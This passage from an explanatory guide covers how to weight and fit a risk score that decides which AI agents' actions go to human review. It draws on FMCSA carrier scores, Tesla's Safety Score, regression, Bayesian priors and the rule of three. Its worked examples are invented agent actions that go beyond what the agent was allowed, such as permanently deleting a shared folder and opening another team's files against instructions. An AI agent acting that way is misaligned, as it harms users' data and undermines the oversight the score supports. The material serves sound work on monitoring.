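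The formula can exaggerate differences. Suppose the ratios in a category run from 1.1 to 1.3 (invented figures). One more violation per inspection is associated with 10% more crashes for the mildest group and 30% more for the worst. The worst group gets ten times the weight of the mildest, although its increase in crashes is only three times as large.

In November 2024, FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* announced that weights of 1 or 2 would replace the old scale and that 959 violations would be combined into 116 groups. Violations from the same group count as one if they are found in the same inspection. FMCSA's *CSA Prioritization Approved Changes Guide* (2024) explains that the combined violation gets a weight of 2 if any violation in it is serious enough to put the driver or vehicle out of service until it is corrected. In the unsafe driving category, it gets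 a weight of 2 if any violation in it can disqualify the driver.

The grouping corrects double counting. An inspector can record bad brakes as one general violation or cite each faulty part separately, and under the old system, the carrier with the more detailed report got more points for the same brakes. But the double counting seems to have affected few selections. When the agency compared versions with and without groups, both without severity weights, the two versions selected 97% of the same carriers.

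### What the simpler weights achieved

To test the changes, the agency selected carriers using records from September 2016 to September 2018 and counted their crashes over the next two years. FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) reports these results for carriers selected in any category other than past crashes:

| Weights | Crashes per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|
| Every violation has a weight of 1 | 6.71 |
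| Every group has a weight of 1 | 6.74 |
| Every group has a weight of 1 or 2 | 6.95 |
| National average, for comparison | 5.00 |

Carriers selected by a simple count of violations had a crash rate 34% above the national average. When serious violations counted double, the selected carriers' crash rate was 39% above average, so even this crude weighting was slightly better at identifying high-risk carriers.

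FMCSA concluded that customised weights mattered less than recording that a violation had occurred. It had also tried weights derived from regression, but it gives no crash rates on this measure for those weights or for the old 1-to-10 scale. The published figures therefore support simple weights as a workable choice, but they can't show how much accuracy the agency would lose or gain by dropping the old scale.

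The whole revised method shows a larger gain, but most of it appears to come from new thresholds rather than new weights. Including carriers selected for past crashes, the crash rate among selected carriers rose by 10%, from 7.08 under the old method to 7.77 under the new one. The agency raised the thresholds by 10 percentiles in two categories that are only weakly related to crashes, driver fitness and hazardous materials. This removed 463 carriers from the selected group and raised the crash rate of those that remained from 7.19 to 7.77.

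The removed carriers had a crash rate of 4.15, below the national average. Since they were fewer than 1% of the selected carriers, they must have operated about 16% of the vehicles to move the selected group's average that far. Much of the improvement came from taking a few large and fairly safe fleets off the list. That is useful if it frees investigators for other work, but it doesn't mean the new method found more dangerous carriers. An operator of AI agents could draw the same wrong conclusion by judging weights only by the harm rate among reviewed actions, because reviewing fewer actions can raise that rate while more harmful actions go unreviewed.

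### Objections to two weights

Many commenters welcomed dropping the old scale, but several thought two values were too few to separate minor violations from serious ones. The American Bus Association warned that the change could hide how strongly a particular violation was linked to risk. Roehl Transport, a trucking company, wanted a weight of 0 for administrative violations that don't contribute to crashes. Another commenter argued that the score would now show which carriers had the most violations rather than which most needed attention.

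FMCSA replied that the number of violations is itself a strong sign of poor safety management. Badly run carriers have violations in many categories, serious or not, and well-run carriers have fewer per inspection. The agency also pointed out that the 1-or-2 weights performed best of the three simplified schemes it evaluated.

This reply is a good answer to the last objection, because if careless carriers break many rules at once, violations are positively correlated and a simple count works well. It is a weaker answer to the Bus Association, since beating two even simpler schemes doesn't show that the new weights are as good as a detailed scale. It also doesn't explain why an administrative violation should have any weight, though the aim of changing carriers' behaviour as well as predicting crashes might justify some.

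The agency had also considered item response theory, a method from educational testing that the National Academies panel recommended. The method estimates a student's ability, which nobody can observe directly, from exam answers, and allows some questions to reveal more than others. Applied to trucking, it would estimate how much each violation reveals about a carrier's underlying safety. The agency completed a study in 2019 but rejected the model as too complex and not accurate enough at identifying carriers for intervention. Five of the seven commenters who mentioned the decision supported it, while the Truck Safety Coalition wanted the agency to run the model alongside the existing system.

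As far as the published record shows, the new weights have not yet been tested in practice. The 2024 notice left the launch date to a later announcement, and FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised in June 2026, still describes weights from 1 to 10. All the evidence for the change comes from simulations on past records, in which carriers could not adapt to the new scoring.

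Even if the simulations are right, the result may not carry over to single AI actions. A carrier's score can combine violations from two years of inspections, so errors in the individual weights often cancel out. An AI action is scored once, from four ratings, and a single weight can decide whether it runs. The trucking evidence would be more relevant to a monthly score for a whole agent.

### Weights in rubrics for written answers

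Rubrics used to grade language models' answers are closer to an action score in that each answer gets only one set of ratings. In tests by Yang and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, better weights beat equal ones, though often by only a few percentage points.

The choice of criteria can matter far more than their weights, as it did when Pan and colleagues replaced audited criteria with model-written ones. Dawes also thought the important step was choosing the right variables. An operator may well gain more from adding a missing dimension or fixing a bad rating guide than from adjusting the weights.

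How much a few percentage points matter depends on how much harm the errors cause. Four more correct choices in 100 pairs of answers might not justify the extra work, but stopping four more destructive deletions in 100 almost certainly would.

### Rescoring actions X and Y

Suppose the operator of the invented rubric decides that departure from authorisation has too little weight. It raises that weight from 10 to 30, lowers irreversibility from 40 to 30 and reach from 30 to 20, and leaves data sensitivity at 20. The two actions from the first section now score

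$$X = 30 + \frac{20}{3} = 36.7 \qquad\qquad Y = \frac{20}{3} + \frac{20}{3} + 30 = 43.3$$

The operator changed the weights to catch more breaches. Under the old weights, X, the permanent deletion of a shared folder, scored 50, and Y, in which the agent opened another team's files against instructions, scored 26.7. Y now ranks above X, but both score below the review threshold of 50, so both run. For this pair, the only effect of the change is that the deletion no longer gets a review. Lowering the threshold to 40 sends Y to a reviewer, but X still runs.

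A sensitivity analysis, which recalculates results under different assumptions, shows how much a change of weights alters decisions beyond two actions. *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that control physical machines, recommends testing several sets of weights. The following table compares two sets across all 256 combinations of ratings in the invented rubric. For irreversibility, reach, data sensitivity and departure from authorisation, in that order, the "original" weights are 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the "new" weights are 30, 20, 20 and 30.

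| Weights | Which actions go to review | Combinations reviewed | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Score of 50 or more | 136 | Reviewed | Runs |
| New | Score of 50 or more | 138 | Runs | Runs |
| New | Score of 40 or more | 185 | Runs | Reviewed |
| New | Score of 36 or more | 199 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Original | Score of 26 or more | 225 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Original | Score of 50 or more, or a 3 on irreversibility or departure | 164 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
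| New | Score of 50 or more, or a 3 on irreversibility or departure | 156 | Reviewed | Reviewed |

At a threshold of 50, replacing the original weights with the new ones removes 19 combinations from the review queue, all rated 0 or 1 on departure from authorisation, and adds 21, all rated 2 or 3. The queue stays almost the same size, but the decision changes for 40 of the 256 combinations, or 16%, even though the two scores have a correlation of about 0.90. Highly correlated scores can still often lead to different decisions about actions near the threshold.

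Equal weights of 25 would send 150 combinations to review at the same threshold. The original, new and equal weights all give the same decision for 210 of the 256 combinations, so the choice among them affects only the other 46, including X. Y runs under all three sets of weights.

An operator should repeat this on its own log, since real actions are not spread evenly over the combinations. It can rescore each action under every set of weights its staff consider reasonable, list the actions whose decisions change, and check what happened after them. The choice of weights can wait if the list is short and contains nothing serious, but even a small change should be reviewed carefully if the list includes deletions of customer records.

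The table also shows that weights and thresholds have to be judged together. Lowering the threshold enough to catch both X and Y means reviewing 199 combinations with the new weights and 225 with the original ones. A veto that sends every combination with a 3 on irreversibility or departure to a reviewer catches both with far fewer reviews. It also makes the choice of weights less important, since switching from the original to the new weights then changes 18 decisions instead of 40.

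## Estimating weights from outcomes

If rescoring a log shows that the choice of weights affects serious decisions, the operator needs evidence about which weights are right. A regression of harm on the ratings can estimate the predictive part of each weight. It estimates these parts together, so each one measures how much its dimension adds to predicted harm when the other ratings are held constant.

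### From a log to a set of weights

The operator starts with a table that lists each action's original ratings, outcome, cost and incident, one action per row. The operator uses replay to get outcomes for stopped actions and leaves out pending ones. If there are too many harmless actions, the operator can keep all the harmful ones and a random tenth of the rest. This doesn't bias the weights, but it makes the odds of harm look ten times as high, so the operator has to subtract ln 10, or about 2.3, from the intercept $b_0$ below.

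The operator then fits a logistic regression of the kind behind the original EPSS, where *p* is now the probability of harm and $r_d$ is the rating on dimension *d*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_d b_d\, r_d$$

The software finds the coefficients under which the recorded outcomes would have been most probable. The coefficients $b_d$ are the predictive weights.

Suppose the intercept is −7 and the other results are as follows. The figures are invented but roughly in line with the earlier replay of 10,000 actions.

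| Dimension | Coefficient | Weight from coefficient alone | Severity term | Weight with severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.8 | 32 | 0.5 | 43.3 |
| Reach | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Data sensitivity | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Departure from authorisation | 1.1 | 44 | 0 | 36.7 |

For action X, the permanent deletion of a shared folder, the log odds are −7 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.5 = −4.1, a probability of 1.6%. For action Y, in which the agent opened another team's files against instructions, the log odds are −7 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 3 × 1.1 = −3.1, a probability of 4.3%. If all harms were equally severe, Y should rank above X.

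A harm that nobody can undo usually costs more. Suppose each step of irreversibility multiplies the average cost by 1.65, whose natural logarithm is 0.5, and the other dimensions don't affect the cost. As long as harm is rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the operator can simply add this severity term $v_d$ to the coefficient. Dividing by the total puts the result on the rubric's scale:

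$$\text{weight}_d = 100 \times \frac{b_d + v_d}{\sum_k (b_k + v_k)}$$

With the coefficients alone, X scores 38.7 and Y scores 52, but adding the severity term changes the scores to 48.9 and 43.3, so X is again the riskier action. The formula works here because every rating runs from 0 to 3. If one dimension had ratings up to 10, the operator would first multiply its terms by 10/3. The old threshold of 50 has no meaning under the new weights, so the operator also needs a new one, such as the score that keeps the number of reviews the same.

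When actions can cause several kinds of harm, such as leaks and outages, a single severity term may be too crude. The operator can fit a separate regression for each kind, multiply each predicted probability by the loss from that harm, and add the products. The operator can then rank actions directly by this expected loss, but it no longer comes from a single set of weights.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits expected harm in a similar way, by analogy with bank lending:

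$$\text{expected harm} \approx \text{probability} \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius}$$

Blast radius here is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars an action can reach, so severity has to be the damage per record or per account. An operator who enters the total cost of an incident as severity and then multiplies by blast radius counts reach twice.

The same work calculates the probability of at least one harmful action in a task as $1-(1-h)^T$, where *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step and *T* is the number of steps. If *h* is 0.1%, the probability is 9.5% for a task of 100 steps and 18.1% for one of 200. Under this formula, doubling the steps less than doubles the risk, although the work describes the increase as faster than linear. Past estimates of *h* are also unreliable, according to the work, because harmful actions are rare and attackers change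 their methods to defeat the estimates.

### What the regression does with a combination

A weighted sum can't capture the extra danger of actions that are both irreversible and unauthorised, but software will fit one to the replay's counts anyway. With only these two dimensions in the model, each rated high or low, the fitted odds ratios are 9.4 for departure from authorisation and 4.7 for irreversibility. Both look convincing, but the predictions are poor:

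| Irreversibility | Departure | Actions | Harmful in the replay | Harmful according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 200 | 24 | 15.8 |
| High | Low | 1,800 | 8 | 16.2 |
| Low | High | 800 | 6 | 14.2 |
| Low | Low | 7,200 | 22 | 13.8 |

The regression matches the total number of harmful actions for each dimension, 32 with high irreversibility and 30 with high departure, but distributes them incorrectly among the groups. It predicts only two-thirds of the harmful actions in the dangerous combination and more than twice the actual number among reversible breaches. An operator who looked only at the coefficients would miss this error. Adding the product of the two ratings to the model makes the predictions match all four counts. The product term multiplies the odds of harm for the combination by about 12.

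### Correlated dimensions

When two ratings usually rise and fall together, the log contains few actions that could show which of them predicts harm. The variance inflation factor measures how much this increases the uncertainty of a coefficient:

$$\text{VIF}_d = \frac{1}{1-R_d^2}$$

Here $R_d^2$ is the share of the variance in dimension *d* that the other dimensions explain. If irreversibility and reach had a correlation of 0.9 and were uncorrelated with the other dimensions, the factor would be 5.3 for both. Standard errors grow with its square root, so they would be 2.3 times as large as they would be if irreversibility and reach were also uncorrelated with each other.

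The sum of the two coefficients is fairly stable across samples, but the split between them varies. One sample might give 0.8 for irreversibility and 0.5 for reach, a second 1.2 and 0.1, and a third 0.3 and 1.0. An action rated 2 on both dimensions scores 2.6 with all three. Action X, rated 3 for irreversibility and 1 for reach, scores 2.9, 3.7 or 1.9, and the odds of harm at 3.7 are six times those at 1.9. The unstable split therefore affects actions with unusual combinations of ratings, which are easy to overlook when most of the log looks fine.

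A penalty makes the split more stable. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood ℓ, the quantity that ordinary regression maximises:

$$\ell(b) - \lambda \sum_d b_d^2$$

The penalty is smallest when correlated dimensions share the effect. Two coefficients of 0.65 have squares that add up to 0.85, while 1.2 and 0.1 give 1.45. The lasso penalises absolute values, which add up to 1.3 in both cases, so it tends to keep one dimension and set the other's coefficient to zero. This is useful for making a short list of predictors but risky in a safety score. If the lasso dropped irreversibility because reach predicted nearly as well, X would lose most of its points.

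*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misaligned behaviour in AI models from their training data, shows how to check such a fit. Its logistic regression has four features and 2,336 training cases. The behaviour emerged in 574 of those cases, or about 143 per feature, compared with 15 harmful actions per dimension in the invented replay. Whether 15 is enough is a question for the decision to reweight. Adding a light ridge penalty did not change the sign of any coefficient or the features' order of importance. But one feature's confidence interval included zero once the analysis allowed for similarity between cases from the same dataset. An operator should make the same allowance for actions from the same incident.

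### Negative coefficients

A regression sometimes gives a dimension a negative coefficient, which would mean, for example, that actions become safer as their irreversibility rating rises. Many designers rule this out in advance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes, as future work, learning the weights of its own score, which rates language models that act as safety judges. The weights would have to be non-negative and add up to 1, and would be chosen to minimize error on held-out data. The score still uses weights that its designers chose.

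This kind of constraint prevents absurd scores but doesn't remove the cause of a negative coefficient. Reviewers may have approved only irreversible actions that had some reassuring feature, or the regression may have divided the effect of two correlated dimensions badly between them. In customer service the negative sign might even be right, if riskier-looking actions fail less often there. A constrained regression gives the dimension a weight of 0 in all three cases, which looks like a finding that it doesn't matter. Running the regression without the constraint first will show whether there is a negative coefficient to explain.

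### Shrinking towards the designers' weights

Ridge regression pulls every coefficient towards 0, so a dimension with little data ends up with almost no weight. For a safety score, it is usually better to pull the coefficients towards the designers' original weights, so that the weights change only as far as the evidence justifies.

The first step is to convert the designers' weights into prior odds ratios, which express what the designers expected before seeing the outcomes. Suppose every 10 points of weight in the invented rubric represent one doubling of the odds of harm between a low and a high rating. Departure from authorisation, with a weight of 10, then has a prior odds ratio of 2, and data sensitivity, with a weight of 20, has one of 4. The conversion should use only the part of a weight that reflects how likely harm is. Irreversibility's full weight of 40 would give a prior odds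 ratio of 16, far above the 4.7 in the fit above, but some of those 40 points probably reflect how bad a permanent loss is.

The designers also have to say how sure they are. A prior standard deviation of 0.5 on the log odds ratio means that they are about 95% sure that their figure is right to within a factor of 2.7 either way. The Bayesian update, which assumes roughly normal errors on the log scale, is an average of the prior *m* and the observed value *x*, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared standard deviation or standard error:

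$$\text{updated} = \frac{m/\tau^2 + x/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}$$

Here τ is the prior standard deviation and *s* the standard error of the observed value. In the replay, the odds ratio for departure from authorisation was 9.2, with a standard error of 0.26 on the log scale. The prior has a precision of 1/0.5², or 4, and the data have one of 14.7 (from the unrounded standard error):

$$\frac{4 \times \ln 2 + 14.7 \times \ln 9.2}{4 + 14.7} = \frac{2.8 + 32.8}{18.7} = 1.90 \qquad e^{1.90} = 6.7$$

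For data sensitivity, the observed ratio was 1.2 and the standard error 0.31, which gives a precision of 10.7:

$$\frac{4 \times \ln 4 + 10.7 \times \ln 1.2}{4 + 10.7} = \frac{5.5 + 2.1}{14.7} = 0.52 \qquad e^{0.52} = 1.7$$

On the designers' scale, the updated odds ratio of 6.7 for departure from authorisation is about 2.7 doublings, or 27 points, and the ratio of 1.7 for data sensitivity is about 0.75 of a doubling, or 7.5 points. The evidence therefore suggests raising the weight for departure from authorisation from 10 to about 27 and lowering the weight for data sensitivity from 20 to about 8, before the operator adds anything for severity. The uncertainty is still large, with 95% intervals of 4.2 to 10.5 for the first ratio and 1.0 to 2.8 for the second.

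A smaller prior standard deviation makes a stronger prior and keeps the result closer to the designers' figure:

| Prior standard deviation | Departure from authorisation | Data sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (strong) | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 (weak) | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| No prior, data only | 9.2 | 1.2 |

The designers should commit to a standard deviation for the prior before anyone sees the outcomes, since otherwise they could choose whichever row suits them. They can judge how strong a prior is by working out how much data would have the same influence. For departure from authorisation, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the designers' opinion about as much influence as a similar replay with 16 harmful actions instead of 60. Designers who wouldn't claim to know that much should use a larger standard deviation.

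With more data, *s* shrinks and the outcomes count for more. By contrast, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a blend that gave incidents a fixed quarter of the weight for every risk they could measure.

The update always produces an estimate between the prior and the observed value, even when the two conflict. A prior odds ratio of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale puts 95% of the probability between 0.75 and 5.3, and the observed ratio of 9.2 is well outside that range. The designers may have been too confident, or something may be wrong with the ratings. Until the operator knows which, neither the prior nor the data clearly supports the updated estimate of 6.7.

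*BurnRiSc* (2026) applies the same idea to a score that looks for signs of burnout in the public activity of open-source developers. It fits weights to people who had disclosed burnout, people whose activity had collapsed and 46 others for comparison, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards an anchor chosen in advance. For an action safety score, the equivalent is

$$\ell(b) - \sum_d \frac{(b_d - a_d)^2}{2\tau^2}$$

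where $a_d$ is the designers' coefficient. This updates all the dimensions together, so it also allows for correlations between them. The *BurnRiSc* procedure repeats the fit with several anchors, to find out whether the weights come from the data or from the starting assumptions, and on 100 random resamples of the data, to find out which weights are stable.

The anchor test can be applied to the replay. If the designers had held the opposite view, with a prior of 4 for departure from authorisation and 2 for data sensitivity, the updated figures would be 7.7 and 1.4 instead of 6.7 and 1.7. Departure from authorisation is well ahead either way, so its lead doesn't depend on which view the designers held.

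### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla has refitted a safety score on outcomes several times and published the coefficients. It rates drivers from 0 to 100 on how they drive, with higher scores for safer driving, and uses the score to price insurance. The formula first predicts the number of collisions per million miles. In version 2.2, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, it begins

$$\text{PCF} = 0.572 \times 1.236^{\,\text{hard braking}} \times 1.323^{\,\text{forced disengagement}} \times 1.024^{\,\text{speeding}} \times \dots$$

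PCF is the predicted collision frequency. Hard braking and speeding are percentages, and forced disengagement is 1 if the car shut off its self-driving system after warning an inattentive driver three times, and 0 otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum like the one in a logistic regression. The score is 122.15 − 38.73 × PCF, which is 100 for a driver with a clean record.

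The logarithms of the multipliers show how the weights have changed. Tesla's *Safety Score* lists the multipliers for version 3.0, which launched on 14 April 2026 according to *Tesla Safety Score v3.0 Is Live* (2026), a post by the car-accessory shop Basenor.

| Factor | Version 1 (6 billion miles) | 2.1 (30 billion) | 2.2 (22 billion) | 3.0 (26.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.212 | 0.230 |
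| Aggressive turning | 0.0194 | 0.0198 | 0.0121 | 0.0077 |
| Unsafe following | 0.0014 | 0.0043 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
| Forced disengagement | 0.276 | 0.236 | 0.280 | 0.166 |
| Late-night driving | – | 0.0591 | 0.0318 | 0.0297 |
| Speeding | – | 0.0045 | 0.0241 | 0.0390 |
| Driving unbuckled | – | 0.0149 | 0.0114 | 0.0109 |
| Forward-collision warnings | 0.0144 | 0.0089 | – | – |

These coefficients aren't comparable until each is multiplied by the range of its factor. In version 2.2, forced disengagement has the largest coefficient, but it can only be 0 or 1, so it raises predicted collisions by at most 32%. Hard braking has a smaller coefficient per percentage point, but it counts up to 5.2 points, at which it triples predicted collisions. The coefficients also depend on the units. The multiplier for collision warnings is 1.023 in Tesla's *Safety Score Beta*, a Canadian page with the first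 formula, and 1.014 on the American page, because the Canadian page counts warnings per 1,000 kilometres instead of per 1,000 miles.

From version 2.2 to 3.0, the coefficient for forced disengagement fell by 41% and the one for speeding rose by 62%. The deduction for a forced disengagement on an otherwise clean record fell from 7.2 points to 3.4, and the deduction for speeding 5% of the time rose from 2.8 points to 4.1.

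Tesla also changed its measurements, so the 62% rise in the speeding coefficient doesn't mean that speeding has become 62% more dangerous. Tesla now measures the factors against miles driven without its self-driving system, and the formula predicts collisions over those miles only. It also revised the risk levels for each hour of the night. Tesla lists no other new definition for speeding or forced disengagement among its key changes. The change in miles probably doesn't explain the rise for speeding. Someone who speeds for 2% of all driving time and lets the car drive itself half the time would now have a figure of 4%, which should, if anything, lower the coefficient per point.

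The previous revision shows how much a coefficient can depend on its factor's definition. In version 2.1, speeding meant driving faster than 85 mph. Version 2.2 added driving more than 20% faster than a car close ahead, and the coefficient for speeding became more than five times as large. Version 2.2 also dropped forward-collision warnings from the score. Insurance Business' *Possible lawsuit pressures Tesla to remove collision alerts from safety score program* reports that a proposed class action in California had blamed false warnings for higher premiums. Whatever the reason for the change, removing a factor can alter the coefficients of factors correlated with it, and the coefficient for hard braking rose by 26%.

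Tesla publishes its multipliers to eight decimal places but gives no standard errors or collision counts. If the base rate in version 2.2 applied to all 22 billion miles, there would have been over 12,000 collisions, so the estimates for common behaviour such as braking may be fairly precise. Forced disengagements are presumably much rarer, and their coefficient fell, rose and fell again over the four versions in the table. Without standard errors, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that variation is noise.

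There also appears to be no published independent validation. *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash* (Mihalascu, 2021) reports the company's claim but no method behind it. The score was then a condition for early access to self-driving software, so users had a strong reason to drive carefully while they were being scored. The comparison wouldn't validate the weights in any case. FICO, the credit-scoring company, ran its own test of its driving score, but it used data that an independent research study had collected from 3,000 drivers over more than 30 million miles.

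Version 3.0 also gives every mile driven with the self-driving system engaged a score of 100, a value that doesn't come from the formula. A driver who scores 70 without the system and uses it for 80% of the miles therefore gets 94 overall. Tesla, which sells the system, publishes no estimate to support the 100. Anyone checking a fitted score should look for fixed values like this one, because refitting the other coefficients doesn't change them.

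### Fitting weights to people's judgements

Outcomes are slow to collect, so most work on fitting AI safety scores uses judgements from people or models instead. The regression is much the same, but the resulting score predicts judgements rather than outcomes.

An early example is SafetyAnalyst, a system from 2024 that decides whether a language model should answer a request. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, have a language model list everyone an answer might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects. It labels each effect by likelihood, extent and immediacy. The harmfulness of answering is a sum over all these effects:

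$$H = \sum_{\text{stakeholder}}\ \sum_{\text{action}}\ \sum_{\text{effect}} \gamma\, W_{\text{action}}\, W_{\text{likelihood}}\, W_{\text{extent}}\, W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

The formula subtracts benefits, and γ discounts both benefits and any effects further in the future. It has 28 adjustable parameters, 16 of them for categories of harmful action. Li and colleagues fitted them to 250 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled benign, keeping every parameter between 0 and 1. On six public benchmarks, the system had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for the best of the other dedicated moderation systems and 0.82 for GPT-4.

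Li and colleagues describe the fitted weights as a measure of the safety values of the people or language models that labelled the prompts. The weights would be strange as measures of harm. Defamation got the highest weight of the 16 categories, above child harm and self-harm. Unlikely effects got a weight close to 0. Significant, substantial and major harms all counted the same, perhaps because a label of "harmful" or "benign" doesn't record how bad the harm would be. A benefit counted for 7.6% as much as a harm, and Li and colleagues suspect that the labels gave too little credit to helpful answers.

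Because the formula multiplies its weights, an unlikely effect contributes almost nothing even if it would be disastrous. A score for agents' actions needs to give such effects more weight, since permanently deleting a production database may be unlikely to go wrong but ruinous if it does. The balanced training set also makes it hard to use the result as a probability, because half of its prompts were harmful, compared with only 0.6% of the actions in the invented replay.

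Later work has kept judgements as the target. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), which looks for conversations with chatbots that become gradually more harmful, learns its weights from dialogues labelled safe or harmful:

$$\lambda \leftarrow (1-\beta)\lambda + \alpha\, S\, \hat z$$

λ is the list of weights, $\hat z$ holds the average risk features of one dialogue, scaled to a length of 1, and *S* is +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. The constants α and β set how fast the weights adapt and how fast old cases fade. Features common in harmful dialogues gain weight, and features common in safe ones lose it. The rule is cheap to run, but unlike a regression it doesn't adjust for overlap, so two features that measure the same thing both gain full weight. The result also depends on the order of the dialogues, because recent ones count more.

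*STARS*, which ranks an agent's calls to installed skills, is closer to an action safety score. It combines a rating of what the skill could do with a rating of the particular call, and it tunes the two weights on 500 labelled calls. The target gives 65% of the weight to a decision to allow, escalate or block the call, and 35% to a heuristic based on the type of attack, the context and the skill's permissions. On 450 calls with a type of attack absent from the training data, the combination identified high-risk calls with an average precision of 0.439, against 0.405 for the better of the two ratings alone. But context and permissions also feed into the ratings, so some of the agreement with the target comes from shared inputs. The developers caution that the heuristic is not a probability that an attack succeeds.

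Judgements can supply value weights but are a poor guide to predictive weights. If reviewers stop nearly every deletion out of habit, a regression on their decisions will give irreversibility a large coefficient, and a test against more of their decisions will confirm it.

### Agent scores without fitted weights

No published action safety score for AI agents appears to have been refitted on incidents from deployment. SARS still uses the weights that Hossain and colleagues chose by argument. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) has 22 adjustable weights, equal by default, and acknowledges that nobody has calibrated them on data.

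Some systems feed outcomes back into a score. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a trust score for agents that combines five weighted dimensions and uses the results of finished actions, human overrides and the agent's behaviour in planted traps. An agent that causes trouble can then lose trust and autonomy. This updates the agent's ratings but doesn't test whether the five dimensions have the right weights.

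Other designs deliberately restrict changes to the weights. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source governance layer for agents. The software never tunes its own weights, and an operator must review recommendations based on data from several organisations before they take effect. Customers can make the default weights stricter but not looser. This stops a careless customer from switching off a protection, but it also prevents customers from correcting a weight that is too high. With the estimates from the invented replay, a customer could raise departure from authorisation from 10 to 27, but could not lower data sensitivity from 20 until the platform changed its default.

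## Harms too rare to estimate

Weights fitted to outcomes reflect only the harms that have already happened. If an agent has logged 10,000 actions without wiping a live database, a regression on that log has no such case to learn from, and it will give almost no weight to a dimension that matters mainly for disasters. That weight may be too low, because disasters can be rare enough to be missing from a log of this size and still account for more expected harm than all the common harms combined.

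### The rule of three

If each action has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the probability of *n* actions without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean log 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound on the rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

$$\ln(1-p) \approx -p \text{ for small } p \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

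If a log of 10,000 actions contains no disasters, the upper bound on the disaster rate is 3 in 10,000. Suppose a disaster is a loss of 1,000,000, and a common harm is a loss of 1,000 and follows 0.6% of actions (invented figures). The common harm then has an expected loss of 6 per action, while the expected loss from disasters could be as high as 300 under the bound. Disasters would match the common harm at a rate of only 6 in a million, and at that rate a log of 10,000 actions would contain no disasters 94% of the time. The operator would need 500,000 actions without a disaster to lower the bound on expected loss to 6.

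The rule assumes that the actions are independent and similar enough to share one probability of disaster. Agents' logs usually violate both assumptions. If only 200 of the 10,000 actions were permanent deletions of live data, the thousands of file reads don't count as evidence about deletions, so the bound for a deletion is 3/200, or 1.5%, which allows an expected loss of up to 15,000. Dependence weakens the evidence too. If the log covers 100 tasks of 100 actions each, and outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.1, then by the cluster formula used earlier for the 700 agents, the log is equivalent to about 900 independent actions instead of 10,000.

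### From a bound to an estimate

The figure of 300 is a pessimistic limit, while the figure of 6 is an average. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare options can mix methods in this way and make the assessments incoherent. The comparison shows that a large loss from disasters is compatible with the log, but it doesn't justify giving disasters 50 times the weight.

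Treating the bound as an estimate can make a danger look smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the cautious rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave her a less than 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using an estimate that combined the record with expert opinion.

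Winkler and his co-authors recommend asking experts for a prior, and they found two questions fairly easy to answer: how likely the event is on any one trial, and what rate the expert is 95% sure it stays below. In their example, an established contrast dye causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has had one. Suppose an expert expects the same 0.15% rate for the new dye and is 95% sure the rate is below 0.75%. That opinion counts as much as data from about 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients without a reaction lowers the estimate to 0.022%, compared with a rule-of-three bound of 1.8%.

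The update is simple if the prior is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If the experts' opinion is worth *m* actions with an average disaster rate of $p_0$, then after *n* clean actions

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{m\,p_0}{m+n}$$

The next table applies this to the invented log. The experts always expect 1 disaster in 10,000 actions, but how sure they are changes from row to row.

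| Opinion worth (actions) | Estimated rate after 10,000 clean actions | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 in 100,000 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 3.3 in 100,000 | 33 |
| 50,000 | 8.3 in 100,000 | 83 |

The common harm gives a loss of 6, so whether disasters matter more depends on how confident the experts are. The operator can't avoid this by choosing a supposedly uninformative prior. Winkler and colleagues show that the usual choices disagree when no events have been observed, and here two of them would give losses of 100 and 50 for disasters. The operator has to look for other evidence about how often they happen.

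### Near misses and Heinrich's ratio

Near misses are the obvious proxy for rare harms because they happen more often. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich concluded from industrial accident records that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. If this ratio were the same everywhere, an operator could estimate the number of major harms by counting near misses and dividing by 300.

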